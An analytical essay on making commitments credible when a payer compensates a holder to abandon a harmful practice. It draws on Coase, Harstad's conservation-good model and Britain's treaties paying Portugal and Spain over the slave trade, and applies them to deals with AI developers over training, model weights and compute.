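# Credible commitment when paying someone to give up a harmful AI capability or practice

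## What an abandonment deal is and which promises it contains

An abandonment deal is an agreement in which one party pays another to give up a harmful capability or practice. The payer suffers the harm or acts for those who do. The holder has the capability or follows the practice, and gets some benefit from it. For example, rich countries have offered poorer ones money to leave tropical forest uncut. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2011) counted Norway among the few active funders, with partnerships in Brazil, Guyana and Indonesia. In a similar deal over artificial intelligence, a government, company or coalition would pay an AI developer or a state to stop building or releasing some kind of system.

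The payer can pay in a day, but the recipient has to stay stopped for years. In that time each side will find reasons to go back on its word, most of which both can foresee when they sign. If neither can believe the other, the deal may fail even though both would gain from it.

### The price range and Coase's bargain

Suppose that a practice is worth 5 a year to the holder and costs the payer 10 a year, in some unit of money. Both sides value money next year at 0.9 of money now (the yearly discount factor). A stream of 5 a year that starts today and never ends is then worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on, which adds up to 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. The payer's losses, calculated the same way, come to 100. The holder gains from stopping at any price above 50, and the payer gains from the deal at any price below 100. At a price of 75, each side gains 25.

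In Harstad's model, the holder is a forest owner, and the price range is the same except for one more term. The price must lie between M and V − G, where M is what the owner would earn by cutting the forest, V is what conservation is worth to the buyer, and G is the buyer's cost of guarding the forest afterwards. In other deals, the counterpart to guarding would be inspection. If the payer in the example must spend 1 a year on inspectors, that spending has a present value of 10, and the maximum price drops from 100 to 90.

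The expectation that two such parties will strike a bargain goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land, where three steers destroy $6 worth of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is not legally liable for the damage, the farmer would pay up to $3 a year to have the herd cut from three to two, and up to $6 for an end to cattle-raising. The cattle-raiser would accept if the animals earn him less than the farmer offers. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he may pay the farmer instead. When a farmer nets $2 from a field where the cattle do $3 of damage, both gain if the cattle-raiser pays him between $2 and $3 to leave it unplanted. Under either rule, the parties give up the less valuable activity, and the law determines only who pays whom.

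The payer will also not pay more than it would cost to protect itself. In Coase's example, a fence costs $9 a year, so a farmer facing $10 of damage from four steers would pay no more than $9 to be rid of them. Likewise, a payer who could shield itself from the practice for 60 would refuse to pay 75 to end it.

Coase's argument assumes that transactions cost nothing, which he called very unrealistic. Real bargainers have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and inspect whether the other side is observing its terms. He added that even with costless transactions, the parties need well-defined rights and legal actions whose results they can forecast. His example therefore assumes a court that will hold the farmer and the cattle-raiser to their agreement. The yearly payments make the court's task easier, because the farmer can withhold next year's money if the herd grows back. If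 he had instead made a single payment of 75 for a permanent stop, he would have no later payment to withhold.

Doubt about whether the holder will keep its promise narrows the range of prices both sides would accept. Suppose the payer believes the holder will keep its promise with probability p, and will otherwise take the money and carry on as before. The deal is then worth 100p to the payer, so at a price of 75 the payer needs p to be at least 0.75. If p is below 0.5, the payer would offer less than 50, which is too little for an honest holder to accept.

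Some experimental evidence supports putting this much weight on commitment. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of a political version of Coase's claim, which says that without transaction costs, parties should agree on efficient policies whoever has the bargaining power. Overall, players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. A laboratory game is very different from a treaty or a corporate buyout, so the result is better evidence that commitment helps than of how much it helps.

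### Three promises in one deal

The holder promises not to resume the practice. A holder that takes the payment of 75 and secretly continues also keeps the 50 it gets from the practice, unless resuming is expensive or the payer can detect it and respond.

The payer promises to pay in full. Once the holder has dismantled the capability, the payer has what it wanted and saves any money it withholds. Even before a deal exists, the payer may prefer to wait as long as the holder does no damage, which is how Harstad explains why conservation markets fail.

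The payer also needs to promise not to buy out the next holder who appears. This promise is seldom in the contract, because it is meant for outsiders who might take up the practice after seeing the last holder collect 75 for dropping it. Suppose one of them does, and the harm returns in full at 10 a year, which is again worth 100. The first 75 cannot be recovered, so paying another 75 again looks like a gain of 25. But the payer would then have spent 150 to stop a harm worth 100. A policy of never paying twice would have served the payer better, provided that newcomers believed it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a harsher case of the same choice, in which a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives but save more through the reputation it earns.

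The order of the steps determines whether the payer or the holder carries the risk. If the money comes first, the payer has to rely on the holder's restraint, and if the dismantling comes first, the holder has to rely on the payer's honesty. A simultaneous swap would remove much of the worry on both sides. A shop purchase comes close to one, but even there buyers and sellers rely on government-backed currency, credit cards and consumer protection (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*). A swap also works only if the thing sold is complete when it changes hands, so it cannot cover a promise to refrain from something for ten years.

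### Credible commitment, time inconsistency and hold-up

A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still find worth keeping when the time comes. Dafoe and colleagues use a car park to show what happens without one. A driver blocks the lane while she waits for another car to pull out of a space. She would gladly let the cars behind her through, but any of them could then take the space. Even if their drivers sincerely promise not to, she has no reason to rely on that promise, so everyone waits.

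Dafoe and colleagues distinguish soft and hard devices for making promises credible. A soft device changes the incentives, for example by penalizing a breach. A hard device removes the option to break the promise, as when an invading army burns the boats it could have retreated in. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as credible when others believe that its maker will follow through. A holder may therefore have every reason to stay stopped and still get no deal, because the payer cannot see those reasons.

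Time inconsistency occurs when a party prefers a plan today but will later prefer to drop it, without having learned anything new. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. Officials warn people not to build there, but people build anyway, the river floods, and after news coverage and a public outcry the government compensates the owners in full. Refusing compensation was the better policy while it could still discourage building, but it stopped being attractive once the houses had flooded. A payer facing its second holder is in the same position.

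The idea comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which applied it to flood control and patents. A patent resembles the payer's promise to pay in full. A government offers inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent, but once the invention exists, the government would do better in the short term by letting everyone copy it.

Hold-up means reopening the terms after the other side has taken an irreversible step. For example, a builder agrees a price for a new kitchen, tears out the old one, and then demands a third more. The family could have walked away before the work began, but now it has no kitchen. In an abandonment deal, either party can be held up, the payer after handing over its money or the holder after scrapping its equipment. Hold-up differs from plain breach because the party reopening the terms still wants a deal, but on terms the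 other would have refused at the start.

### Fines, compensated bans, subsidies and ransoms

With a fine, the holder pays for continuing instead of being paid to stop. The incentive can be just as strong. In Coase's example, the third steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 whether he owes the farmer $3 in damages or gives up $3 that the farmer would have paid him to do without it. But imposing a fine requires power over the holder, which a foreign government or a private coalition usually lacks. A fine also threatens the holder with a new loss for each breach, while money the holder has already received creates no such threat.

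Under a ban with compensation, the holder has no say. The law ends the practice, and a statute or a court sets the sum, usually based on what the holder has lost. In the example, that would be about 50, whereas a voluntary bargain could have settled anywhere up to 100. The holder's promise matters less because the law binds the holder regardless. The doubt is instead about the state, which may pay late or repeal the ban after an election.

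A subsidy for safer conduct leaves the activity in place and changes how the holder carries it out. In another of Coase's examples, a farmer could switch to a crop that earns him $1 instead of $2 but cuts the cattle damage from $3 to $1. A cattle-raiser who is liable for the damage gains by paying the farmer between $1 and $2 to switch, and the farmer goes on farming. Paying an AI company to improve its security would be a subsidy in this sense, since the company would keep its models and go on training new ones.

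A ransom differs from an abandonment deal in how the holder would fare without the money. A forest owner has his own use for the timber, so the price in the example cannot go below 50. A kidnapper has little use for a captive except to sell her freedom, so the lowest price he would accept is near zero. Commitment matters in ransoms too. Hammond and colleagues observe that ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. The boundary between ransoms and abandonment deals is not sharp. Harstad applies the same model to forests and human hostages, and Coase conceded that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd to extract a larger payment. A holder who built up the practice partly to be bought out is somewhat like a kidnapper.

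### What a payer could buy in AI

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Training a leading model takes a vast amount of compute, but the result is a set of files. Hammond and colleagues call easy duplication a fundamental fact about software-based AI systems. The most likely holders are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, and the states that support or host them.

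A payer might buy the end of a training programme. The developer can halt the current run quickly, but it still has the staff, code, data and chips to start another. Nearly all the value of the deal therefore depends on the developer not starting a successor run in later years.

Deleting weights looks more like a one-time event. Once every copy is gone, nobody can run the model, and the developer would have to pay for the training again to get it back. But erasing one copy is no evidence that the others are gone, and a company that has deleted its weights still knows how it made them. Hammond and colleagues remark that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas people and organisations cannot reliably forget at will. Deletion therefore comes with two continuing duties, to keep no hidden copy and not to train a replacement.

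Surrendering chips comes closest to a pure event. Chips are physical objects, so the payer can count them on delivery and the holder cannot keep a copy. But the holder can buy or rent other chips, so a payer who wants it to remain without large amounts of compute is again paying for conduct.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a payer might pay one to stop doing this for models the payer considers dangerous. The payer buys only the developer's continued restraint with each new model, because the developer hands over and destroys nothing. A single upload breaches the deal, and neither party can recall the copies that strangers then download. In the example, a holder who resumes causes the payer harm of 10 a year until it stops again. But after a release, the harm from that model no longer depends on what the developer does, so paying it to stop again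 would not reduce that harm. For the same reason, the deal can cover only models whose weights are still private.

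## Why the holder's promise weakens once it has been paid

In the earlier example, before signing, the holder compares a price of 75 with a practice worth 50 to it. Once it has been paid, it keeps the 75 whether or not it resumes, so the price no longer affects its choice. A holder may therefore sign in good faith and find soon afterwards that it would rather resume.

### The resumption condition

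After a single payment in full, the holder gains by resuming if

50 > R + P

Here R is the restart cost, which is what the holder would have to spend to regain what it gave up. P is the expected penalty, which is the size of any punishment times the chance of suffering it. Suppose restarting costs 10 and the holder expects a 50% chance of a penalty of 30. The right side is then 10 + 15 = 25, and resuming leaves the holder 25 better off. To keep the holder from resuming, the payer would need an expected penalty of at least 40, such as a 50% chance of losing 80.

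Raising the price from 75 to 95 doesn't change either side of the condition. It only increases what the payer loses if the holder resumes, so the payer would have to be 95% sure, instead of 75%, that the holder won't resume.

A holder that accepts a low price may be planning to restart. An honest holder wants at least 50 to give up the practice. A holder that plans to stop, take the money and restart expects to lose only 25, so it would accept any price above that. If a holder agrees to stop for 30, either the practice is worth less to it than the payer thought or it plans to restart.

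The figure of 50 applies only if a holder who resumes can carry on forever. If the payer shuts the practice down after two years, the holder has gained only 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, which does not cover the restart cost of 10. After three years the holder has gained 13.55, enough to make restarting worthwhile. The incentive to resume therefore depends largely on the detection lag, the time between a secret resumption and its discovery, and on how far dismantling raises the restart cost. Payment by instalments would also add to the cost of resuming.

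### When the payment might still count

The condition leaves out reciprocity. People often return a favour even when nobody makes them, and a holder that feels bound by the money would dislike breaking its word. If it would dislike this as much as losing 30, then 30 is added to R and P on the right side. A larger payment could help here, since it may create a stronger sense of obligation. But in a company or a government, the people who accepted the money eventually leave, and their successors may feel no such obligation.

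In the 1810s, Britain agreed to pay Portugal and Spain to restrict their slave trades, then tried to rely on their sense of obligation. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts*, a legal history of the treaties, found that British diplomats spent years reminding both governments that they had taken money in advance. The diplomats were still doing so in 1839, and neither government had made a serious effort to enforce its ban. The sums were far smaller than what real abolition would have cost the two countries, so the case is weak evidence of how a generous payment would have worked.

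A payment can also change what the practice is worth to the holder. A government that tolerated the practice because it needed the revenue may care less about 5 a year once it has received 75. If the practice's value to the government falls from 50 to 20, it no longer gains by resuming when R + P is 25. But cash can make resumption easier. A holder that could not have borrowed the 10 it needs to restart can now use the payment. An AI company, for instance, could spend the money on chips for its next training run.

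Most holders also want other things from the payer, such as trade, loans or protection. If those dealings bring the holder 4 a year, they are worth 40 in total. If restarting meant certain loss of them, that loss plus a restart cost of 10 would be just enough to keep the holder stopped. Portugal was in something like this position in 1815, because it depended heavily on Britain for money and military support. But ending such dealings would usually hurt the payer too, so the holder may doubt that the payer would do it.

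### Penalties are promises too

The payer threatens a penalty now but would impose it later, so the holder has to ask whether the payer will still want to impose it then. Suppose the holder has resumed the practice and is again costing the payer 10 a year. If a blockade would end the practice completely and cost 6 a year, the payer gains by imposing it, and the holder should expect it. If the blockade would cost 12 a year, the payer does better to put up with the harm. The holder can work this out too, so it will ignore the threat.

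A threat of partial enforcement is also believable only if enforcement costs less than the harm it prevents. If enforcement removes a share s of the yearly harm of 10, the payer will enforce only when the yearly cost is below 10s. For example, a patrol that stops a fifth of the practice prevents harm of 2 a year, so it must cost less than 2 a year. A treaty could threaten a fine of 200, but the fine would not deter anyone if collecting it cost more than the harm it would prevent.

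The 75 no longer affects the payer's calculation either. The payer may be furious at having paid for nothing, but the size of the payment does not make enforcement more worthwhile unless enforcement recovers the money.

Before the deal, the payer would like to commit to enforcing it however much that would hurt the payer, because if the holder believes the threat, the payer never has to carry it out. After a breach, the threat has already failed to prevent it, and carrying it out would only hurt the payer. The payer then has the same time inconsistency as the flood-plain officials.

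A payer that deals with many holders has more reason to enforce, because ignoring one breach would encourage other holders to break their promises. It can also assign enforcement to people who profit from it. As Martinez describes, British naval officers received a share of the prize money for each slave ship they captured, so a captain had his own reason to chase slavers regardless of what ministers in London thought. And the payer can make enforcement easier in advance, for instance by getting the holder's consent to searches and seizures. Britain's payments to Portugal and Spain helped it get such consent.

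### What Britain agreed to pay Portugal and Spain

Britain banned the slave trade under its own flag in 1807. During the Napoleonic Wars it also seized foreign slave ships, and in 1816 its colonial prize courts tried 30 of them, or 14% of the slaving voyages known from that year. But in December 1817 a British court ruled, in the case of the French ship *Le Louis*, that the navy could not search another country's merchant ships in peacetime unless they were pirates or a treaty allowed it. Britain therefore needed the consent of the states whose ships it wanted to seize.

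Britain won Portugal's agreement in January 1815 through what Martinez calls a combination of bribery and threats. It promised £300,000 to settle claims over Portuguese ships that British cruisers had detained before June 1814. Under the *Convention between Great Britain and Portugal*, as printed in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, Britain gave up any say over how Portugal's ruler used the money, so it could not, for example, insist that he spend it on moving traders into other business.

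The next day Portugal agreed to ban its subjects from slaving north of the equator, and Britain cancelled what remained of a £600,000 loan from 1809. The agreement, reproduced on the naval history website pdavis.nl as *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, let Portuguese ships go on carrying captives from Portuguese territory south of the equator to Portugal's own colonies, and Britain undertook not to interfere with them. The two governments left the date of a full ban to a later treaty. Most of Portugal's slave trade went to Brazil, so the deal left the larger part of it alone.

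By 1817 Britain had apparently not paid the £300,000. A new convention that July required it to pay half six months after ratification and the rest three months later, plus 5% interest backdated to 1815. In the same convention, Portugal accepted searches of its ships and joint courts to try them.

Spain had turned down a larger offer for immediate abolition, which Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, later told Parliament was £850,000 and a loan of 10 million dollars. In the treaty of 23 September 1817, Britain agreed to pay £400,000. The whole sum was due in London on 20 February 1818, according to the text in Hansard, *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty*. Slaving north of the equator became illegal when the two sides exchanged ratifications, with six months' grace for voyages under way. The full ban began only on 30 May 1820, more than two years after the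 payment date.

A member of Parliament named Gordon raised this risk in the debate of 9 February 1818. According to Hansard, he said that Britain was giving money "on chance" for something it could not receive for three years. Supporters of the treaty replied that merchants in Havana had offered the Spanish government £2 million, five times the British sum, to let them continue. They took its refusal as evidence of good faith. Gordon doubted that the merchants had so much money, but said that if they did, Spain could accept the £400,000 from Britain and then collect from the merchants too. This is the resumption condition in practice, since Spain would keep the British money whatever it did next. Gordon still thought the sum worth spending, because it would give Britain a strong claim against Spain later. Members voted 56 to 4 in favour.

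Another member, James Mackintosh, also distrusted Spain's word but argued that the treaty "left nothing to the faith of the Spanish government", because British cruisers could now search and seize Spanish slave ships. Castlereagh likewise cared far more about the enforcement articles than about Spain's formal agreement to abolish the trade. On this view, Britain paid mainly for the right to enforce abolition.

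Mackintosh overlooked enforcement on land, where the treaty left Spain to choose its own measures. Spain's government received the money, but traders and planters in Cuba also had to stop, and they went on profiting from slavery while local officials ignored the violations. Havana's port authorities cleared ships that were obviously fitted out for slaving. In 1836, more than fifteen years after Spain's full ban, a Havana newspaper carried an advertisement for newly imported Africans.

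### The mixed courts

The treaties set up mixed courts, one in British territory and one in the partner's, which began work in 1819. Each country appointed a judge and an arbitrator. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to decide which country's arbitrator would settle the case, and nobody could appeal. A court could free the captives and confiscate the ship.

Britain dominated the most active courts, which sat at Freetown in Sierra Leone. Other countries often left their seats there empty, and British judges alone decided 81 of the 109 cases in the Anglo-Brazilian court. The Freetown courts condemned 484 ships and released 29, while those at Rio de Janeiro condemned 25 and released 14. Together the mixed courts freed nearly 80,000 people, about 65,000 of them at Freetown. In Cuba and Brazil, however, many of those people ended up in repeated "apprenticeships" that differed little from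 slavery.

Martinez calculates that on average 18.8% of known slaving voyages from 1830 to 1845 ended in a mixed court, with a peak of 39% in 1835. These shares are probably too high, because historians used court records to compile the list of voyages. The treaties had made seizure lawful in peacetime, but even by the 18.8% average it was only about as common as in the last years of the war, when Britain's own courts tried 20% of known voyages in 1814 and 18% in 1815.

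Most traders evidently thought the remaining chance of success was worth the risk. The mixed courts could confiscate a ship but not punish its owner or crew. Officials at Freetown complained that sailors from condemned ships went straight back to work on other slave ships. The courts auctioned the condemned ships, and traders could buy them for new voyages until officials began to break some of them up. Both the penalty and the restart cost were therefore lower than one might infer from the number of condemned ships.

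### Empty ships and changes of flag

Under both treaties of 1817, a cruiser could detain a ship only if it found captives aboard who had come from a prohibited part of the coast, so a slaver that had not yet loaded anyone was safe. Even a ship full of captives could go free because of where it was caught. A British cruiser captured the *Maria da Gloria* with more than four hundred captives, but the court at Rio refused the case because the ship was Portuguese rather than Brazilian. A prize crew sailed it back across the Atlantic to Freetown, where the judges released it because it was captured south of the equator. The ship then set off for the Americas again with its captives still on board.

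Britain pressed for an equipment clause, which would let cruisers seize a ship fitted out for slaving even if it carried no captives. Spain signed one in June 1835. Slaving under the Spanish flag then fell noticeably, while slaving under the Portuguese flag rose sharply. Martinez warns that the trade as a whole was growing and that other causes may have played a part. Still, one would expect slavers to change flags when the risk rises for one country's ships but not another's. In 1839 Britain began seizing Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent. Use of the Portuguese flag declined, and in 1842 Portugal accepted a new treaty with an equipment clause.

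Altogether, the mixed courts condemned at least 225 ships that had no captives aboard. At about 400 people per ship, these could have carried some 90,000 people, although traders probably sent some of them on other ships.

### Brazil and the Act of 1845

Brazil became independent of Portugal in 1822, and in 1826 it joined the treaty system in return for British recognition. Recognition resembles a lump sum, because the country that grants it cannot easily take it back. The treaty made slave imports illegal after 1829, but Brazil's legislature never ratified a clause covering ships equipped for slaving but carrying no slaves. From 1839 the British judges on the Anglo-Brazilian courts condemned such ships anyway, on a reading of the treaty that Martinez thinks was probably wrong in law.

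The treaty lapsed in 1845, according to the chronology on pdavis.nl, and the Anglo-Brazilian courts closed. Parliament responded with the Aberdeen Act, which allowed British courts to try Brazilian slave ships without a Brazilian judge. The Act let Britain act more freely at sea, but traders who reached Brazil could still land and sell their captives. British forces began operating in Brazilian waters in 1849. Brazil's government began to suppress the traffic in 1850, and the traffic had ended by 1853.

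Until then, a trader had good reason to doubt that Britain would keep up the effort. Britain was acting on behalf of people in Africa, so its willingness to pay for patrols depended on opinion at home. In 1814 more than 750,000 people, out of a population of about 12 million, signed petitions against a peace treaty that let France resume the trade. But by the late 1840s Parliament was debating whether to give up. Commodore Charles Hotham, who had commanded the squadron off West Africa, testified that he knew of no way to suppress the trade and suggested legalizing it with Brazil for a fixed period. In March 1850 the House of Commons voted 232 to 154 against a motion to leave the treaties and withdraw the ships, which would have passed if forty members had changed sides.

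Traders had reacted quickly to such signals before. In 1840 a British captain, Joseph Denman, landed at Gallinas on the West African coast and, with the local chief's help, burned the storehouses of Spanish slave traders. The government promoted him, other captains copied him, and the trade in that region dropped steeply. Then a new foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, circulated a letter with the government lawyers' opinion that such raids were illegal. The traders soon learned of it and resumed the trade.

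### How historians divide the credit

The payments did not soon reduce the number of captives. Eltis (2009), in *Was Abolition of the U.S. and British Slave Trade Significant*, reports that by the 1820s the transatlantic trade was almost back to its late eighteenth-century peak. Ships trading south of the equator carried most of the captives, and much of this traffic was outside Britain's deal with Portugal. The figure therefore gives a fair idea of how little Britain had bought, but it is a poor measure of how far Portugal broke its promise. Spain's ban covered the whole coast from 1820, so Spain has less of an excuse. The trade to Cuba still lasted into the 1860s, falling sharply in the late 1840s and rising again in the 1850s.

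Historians disagree more about the naval campaign. Eltis considers the British and American bans of 1807 and later attempts at suppression important, even though numbers recovered. Nelson (2015) notes in *Liberated Africans in the Atlantic World* that scholars have generally regarded the mixed courts as a step towards effective abolition that did not deter slave traders. Martinez gives the courts more weight, citing the tens of thousands of people they freed and evidence that patrols raised the price of captives and the cost of insurance. Some of her witnesses were naval officers defending their own work, but the rise in prices appears in a wide range of sources.

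Martinez gives domestic politics much of the credit for ending the slave trade. The oceans were too big to police, and traders were most vulnerable where they landed and sold their captives. Only the authorities in Brazil and Cuba could act there, and the trade ended once they enforced their own laws. British pressure helped bring about that enforcement in Brazil. For Cuba, Martinez sees the turning point as an 1862 treaty in which the United States finally let Britain search its ships. Slavers then had no flag left to protect them from searches, and Cuban officials enforced the ban more actively as they came to see the trade's end as inevitable.

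The money seems to have helped Britain get signatures and search rights from Spain and Portugal, though Martinez finds their motives not entirely clear. Other countries' decisions suggest that payment was neither necessary nor always enough. The Netherlands accepted searches and mixed courts with little persuasion. France refused an offer of cash or a West Indian island in 1814. It banned the trade the following year, after Napoleon had done so while briefly back in power.

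## Why the payer delays even when paying is worth it

Britain paid Spain and Portugal, but many deals that would benefit both sides never happen because the payer keeps putting off the payment. Harstad asked why rich countries buy so little tropical forest, even though they seem to value it at more than its owners can earn by cutting it. His answer is that these countries only want the forest to stay as it is, so while the owner leaves it standing, they already have what they would be paying for.

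Harstad uses the term "conservation good" for something a buyer wants left intact, such as a forest. The buyer loses nothing by waiting another year to pay, unless the owner starts cutting down trees in the meantime. Someone who wants a car, by contrast, can't drive it until she buys it, so she goes without it while she waits.

The argument for delay applies to harms that have not begun. In the example used so far, the holder already follows the practice and the payer loses 10 a year. Postponing a payment of 75 for a year would save the payer 7.5 at a discount factor of 0.9 but cause it another 10 of harm, so it does better to pay at once.

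Now suppose the holder has not started but could at any time. If it did, it would gain 50 in total, and the payer would lose 100 with no way to undo the harm. A developer that has kept a dangerous model's weights private but could publish them is in roughly this position. A year's delay still saves the payer 7.5, and the payer loses nothing if the holder does not act during that year.

### Harstad's model

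The model has one payer and one holder. Each year the payer first decides whether to buy. If it doesn't, the holder decides whether to use what it has, which for a forest owner means cutting. The game ends when the payer buys or the holder uses the good. Otherwise both face the same decisions the next year. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- C is the value of use to the holder.
- E is the payer's loss if the holder uses the good.
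- D is the payer's direct benefit from owning the good, apart from preventing its use. D is zero if the payer wants nothing else from it, and negative if the payer would have to guard it.
- P is the price. (In the resumption condition, P stood for the expected penalty.)
- δ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example.

Harstad calls something a conservation good if D < C < D + E. This means the payer would not buy it for its own sake at any price the holder would accept, but both sides could gain from a deal that prevents its use. The example meets this condition, with D = 0, C = 50 and E = 100.

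If the game lasted only one year, the deal would go through. An unpaid holder would have no later sale to wait for, so it would certainly use the good, and the payer would pay 75 to avoid losing 100.

With more years to come, the holder has a reason to wait. Suppose the payer is certain to buy next year for 75. The holder can gain 50 by using the good now, or wait for a sale worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 today, so it waits. But if the holder will wait, the payer has no need to buy. Suppose instead that the payer never buys. Then the holder has no reason to wait and uses the good. This costs the payer 100, so the payer would have done better to buy for 75.

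There is no equilibrium in pure strategies, which means that for any pair of definite plans, at least one side could do better by changing its own.

The problem arises whenever P is greater than C/δ, because the holder then prefers a certain sale next year to using the good now. In the example, C/δ is 50/0.9, or about 55.6. At a price between 50 and 55.6, the holder would not wait even for a certain sale, so the payer buys at once because that is the only way to prevent the harm.

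### How often the payer buys in time

Above 55.6, if both sides behave the same way every year, the only equilibrium has each of them acting at random. The payer buys with a probability b that makes the holder indifferent between using the good and waiting:

b = C / (P − C) × (1 − δ) / δ

An unpaid holder uses the good with a probability c that makes the payer indifferent between buying and waiting:

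c = (1 − δ)(P − D) / (E − δ(P − D))

At a price of 75, b is 50/25 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.22, and c is 7.5/32.5, or about 0.23. So in the first year, the payer buys in 22% of cases, and in another 18% it doesn't buy and the holder uses the good. In the remaining 60%, neither happens and they go on to the next year. The payer eventually buys in about 55% of cases. In the other 45%, the holder uses the good, although a sale would have left both sides better off.

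Real governments don't choose at random, but the model can also apply to gradual change. Harstad shows that if the good is divisible, as a forest is, b and c can be the shares of it that the payer buys and the owner cuts each year.

The chance of a purchase falls to 40% as the discount factor approaches 1. The discount factor is close to 1 when the two sides can act every day instead of every year, because money tomorrow is worth almost as much as money today. The payer moves first in each period, which gives it a useful chance to buy before the holder can act if periods last a year, but this advantage disappears if they last a day.

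The price matters even more. These are the results of the same formulas for three prices, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| Price | Payer buys in a given year | Unpaid holder uses the good in a given year | Payer eventually buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56% | 13% | 91% |
| 75 | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| 90 | 14% | 47% | 25% |

A higher price makes the payer more inclined to wait, so it takes a greater threat to make it pay. The holder gains nothing from a higher price because the payer is also less likely to pay it. The holder's expected payoff at the start is C/δ, or 55.6, at all three prices. The payer doesn't gain from delay either. At a price of 75, its expected loss is 75, the same as if it had bought at once. The holder therefore bears the whole joint loss from delay, which is about 19 compared with an immediate sale at that price.

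A holder that could commit to a price of 55 would therefore sell at once and do almost as well as one asking 90. But Harstad notes that announcing a low price has no effect if the holder can raise it once the payer starts negotiating. The holder does gain by making its own use of the good more profitable, because the payer is then more likely to buy.

Harstad illustrates the delay with a Roman legend. A woman offered King Tarquinius nine books of prophecy for a steep price, and he refused. She burned three and asked the same price for the other six, and he refused again. She burned three more, and he paid the full price for the last three. The king could put off buying as long as he expected the books to be there when he needed them.

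He also gives a recent case from the Solomon Islands, where villagers had agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group. According to the newspaper report he cites, they received little of the money and retaliated by killing as many as 900 dolphins. This is weaker evidence for the model because the two sides had already made a deal, so the villagers may just have been responding to a broken promise.

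### Buying or renting restraint

The payer could instead rent, by paying the holder each year to leave the good alone. A forest owner who hopes to collect rent again next year has a reason to keep illegal loggers out. A foreign buyer would have to pay for guards itself, and perhaps defend its purchase against a government trying to take the land back. Harstad represents these costs with a negative D.

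Each time a rental contract expires, the payer may again delay paying and the holder may again lose patience. A sale prevents this from recurring. If short rentals are repeated at a price worth waiting for, the holder will almost certainly use the good eventually.

In the 2013 version of the paper, once the payer has contacted the holder, both prefer a one-year rental to a sale if the payer's guarding cost, −D, is positive and

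−D > (δP − C) / (1 − δ)

Suppose the two sides in the example split the gains from a sale equally. A high guarding cost then also lowers the price they would agree on. Renting is better for both if guarding would cost the payer more than about 32 in total, or 3.2 a year. If it would cost more than 50, no sale price would suit both sides, so renting is the only option. Longer leases make renting more attractive because they need renewing less often. With ten-year leases, the threshold above which renting is better for both drops from about 32 to about 8.

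Harstad's 2013 abstract lists three conditions under which renting is better: the payer places a low value on conservation, the holder places a high value on use, and the payer's guarding cost is high. The abstract of the 2016 journal version lists only the last two. The payer's value matters in the 2013 formula because a higher value raises the sale price, which raises the threshold for renting. The other two conditions are safer to rely on because they appear in both versions.

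Harstad infers that countries will buy conservation at home, where guarding is cheap, and rent it abroad. National parks and international forest payments fit this pattern, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. Countries may also rent forest conservation abroad so that, like Coase's farmer, they can withhold next year's money.

### Avoiding the table and missing deadlines

Delay in the model depends on the payer being free to stay away from negotiations. Without this freedom, Harstad says, the payer and the holder would agree immediately. He calls the assumption strong and crucial. It seems reasonable for a government that receives an unsolicited offer from abroad, since it can choose not to reply. It is less reasonable if both sides belong to a body that meets regularly and has the offer on its agenda, although even there a government can send someone with no authority to agree.

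Harstad also considers only behaviour that is the same every year. If behaviour can depend on the date, the deal may go through at once. Suppose both sides expect the payer to buy only in years 1, 5, 9 and so on, and expect the holder to use the good if one of those years passes without payment. If the payer skips year 1, the next sale is four years away and worth 0.9⁴ × 75 = 49.2 to the holder. That is slightly less than the 50 the holder can get by using the good now, so it would carry out its threat. The payer knows this, so it treats year 1 as a deadline and pays.

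Harstad objects that both sides would want to extend the deadline as soon as the payer missed it. If year 1 has passed without payment and the holder is about to act, both would gain by moving the payment to year 2. The holder would get a sale worth 67.5 rather than 50, and the payer would pay 75 rather than lose 100. A payer that expects an extension has no reason to meet the original deadline. Harstad shows that any equilibrium that survives such renegotiation settles into the random pattern after at most two periods. A deadline therefore helps only if the holder can commit not to extend it.

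### When several payers would benefit

Suppose a second payer would also lose 100 if the holder used the good. There is then twice as much harm to prevent, but each payer would prefer the other to pay. In Harstad's model, if all the payers behave alike, the overall rate of buying is the same as with a single payer. But the holder uses the good sooner, because a payer that hopes someone else will buy needs to face a greater threat before it is willing to pay.

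If the two sides can act at any moment, a single payer in the example eventually buys in 40% of cases. The chance that any payer buys is 25% with two payers and 19% with ten. These figures assume each payer would lose the full 100, so with ten payers the holder usually causes 1,000 of harm to gain 50.

Harstad doubts that this outcome would last. If one payer became slightly more likely to buy, the others would do best to stop paying altogether and get the benefit for free. The chance of a sale would then return to what it was with a single payer.

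But this solution requires a payer willing to cover the whole price. If ten payers would each lose 10, none of them would pay 75 alone, so they would have to pool their money. An early contributor then risks the others giving too little and the deal falling through. A promised refund can remove most of that risk, but not the temptation to let others pay.

### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

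In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, made an offer of this kind at the United Nations. Ecuador would leave 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of its reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon in return for $3.6 billion from the rest of the world. *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013), a digest from the Convention on Biological Diversity, describes this as half of the revenue Ecuador expected to lose, with the other half being Ecuador's own contribution. ITT stands for the three oil fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini.

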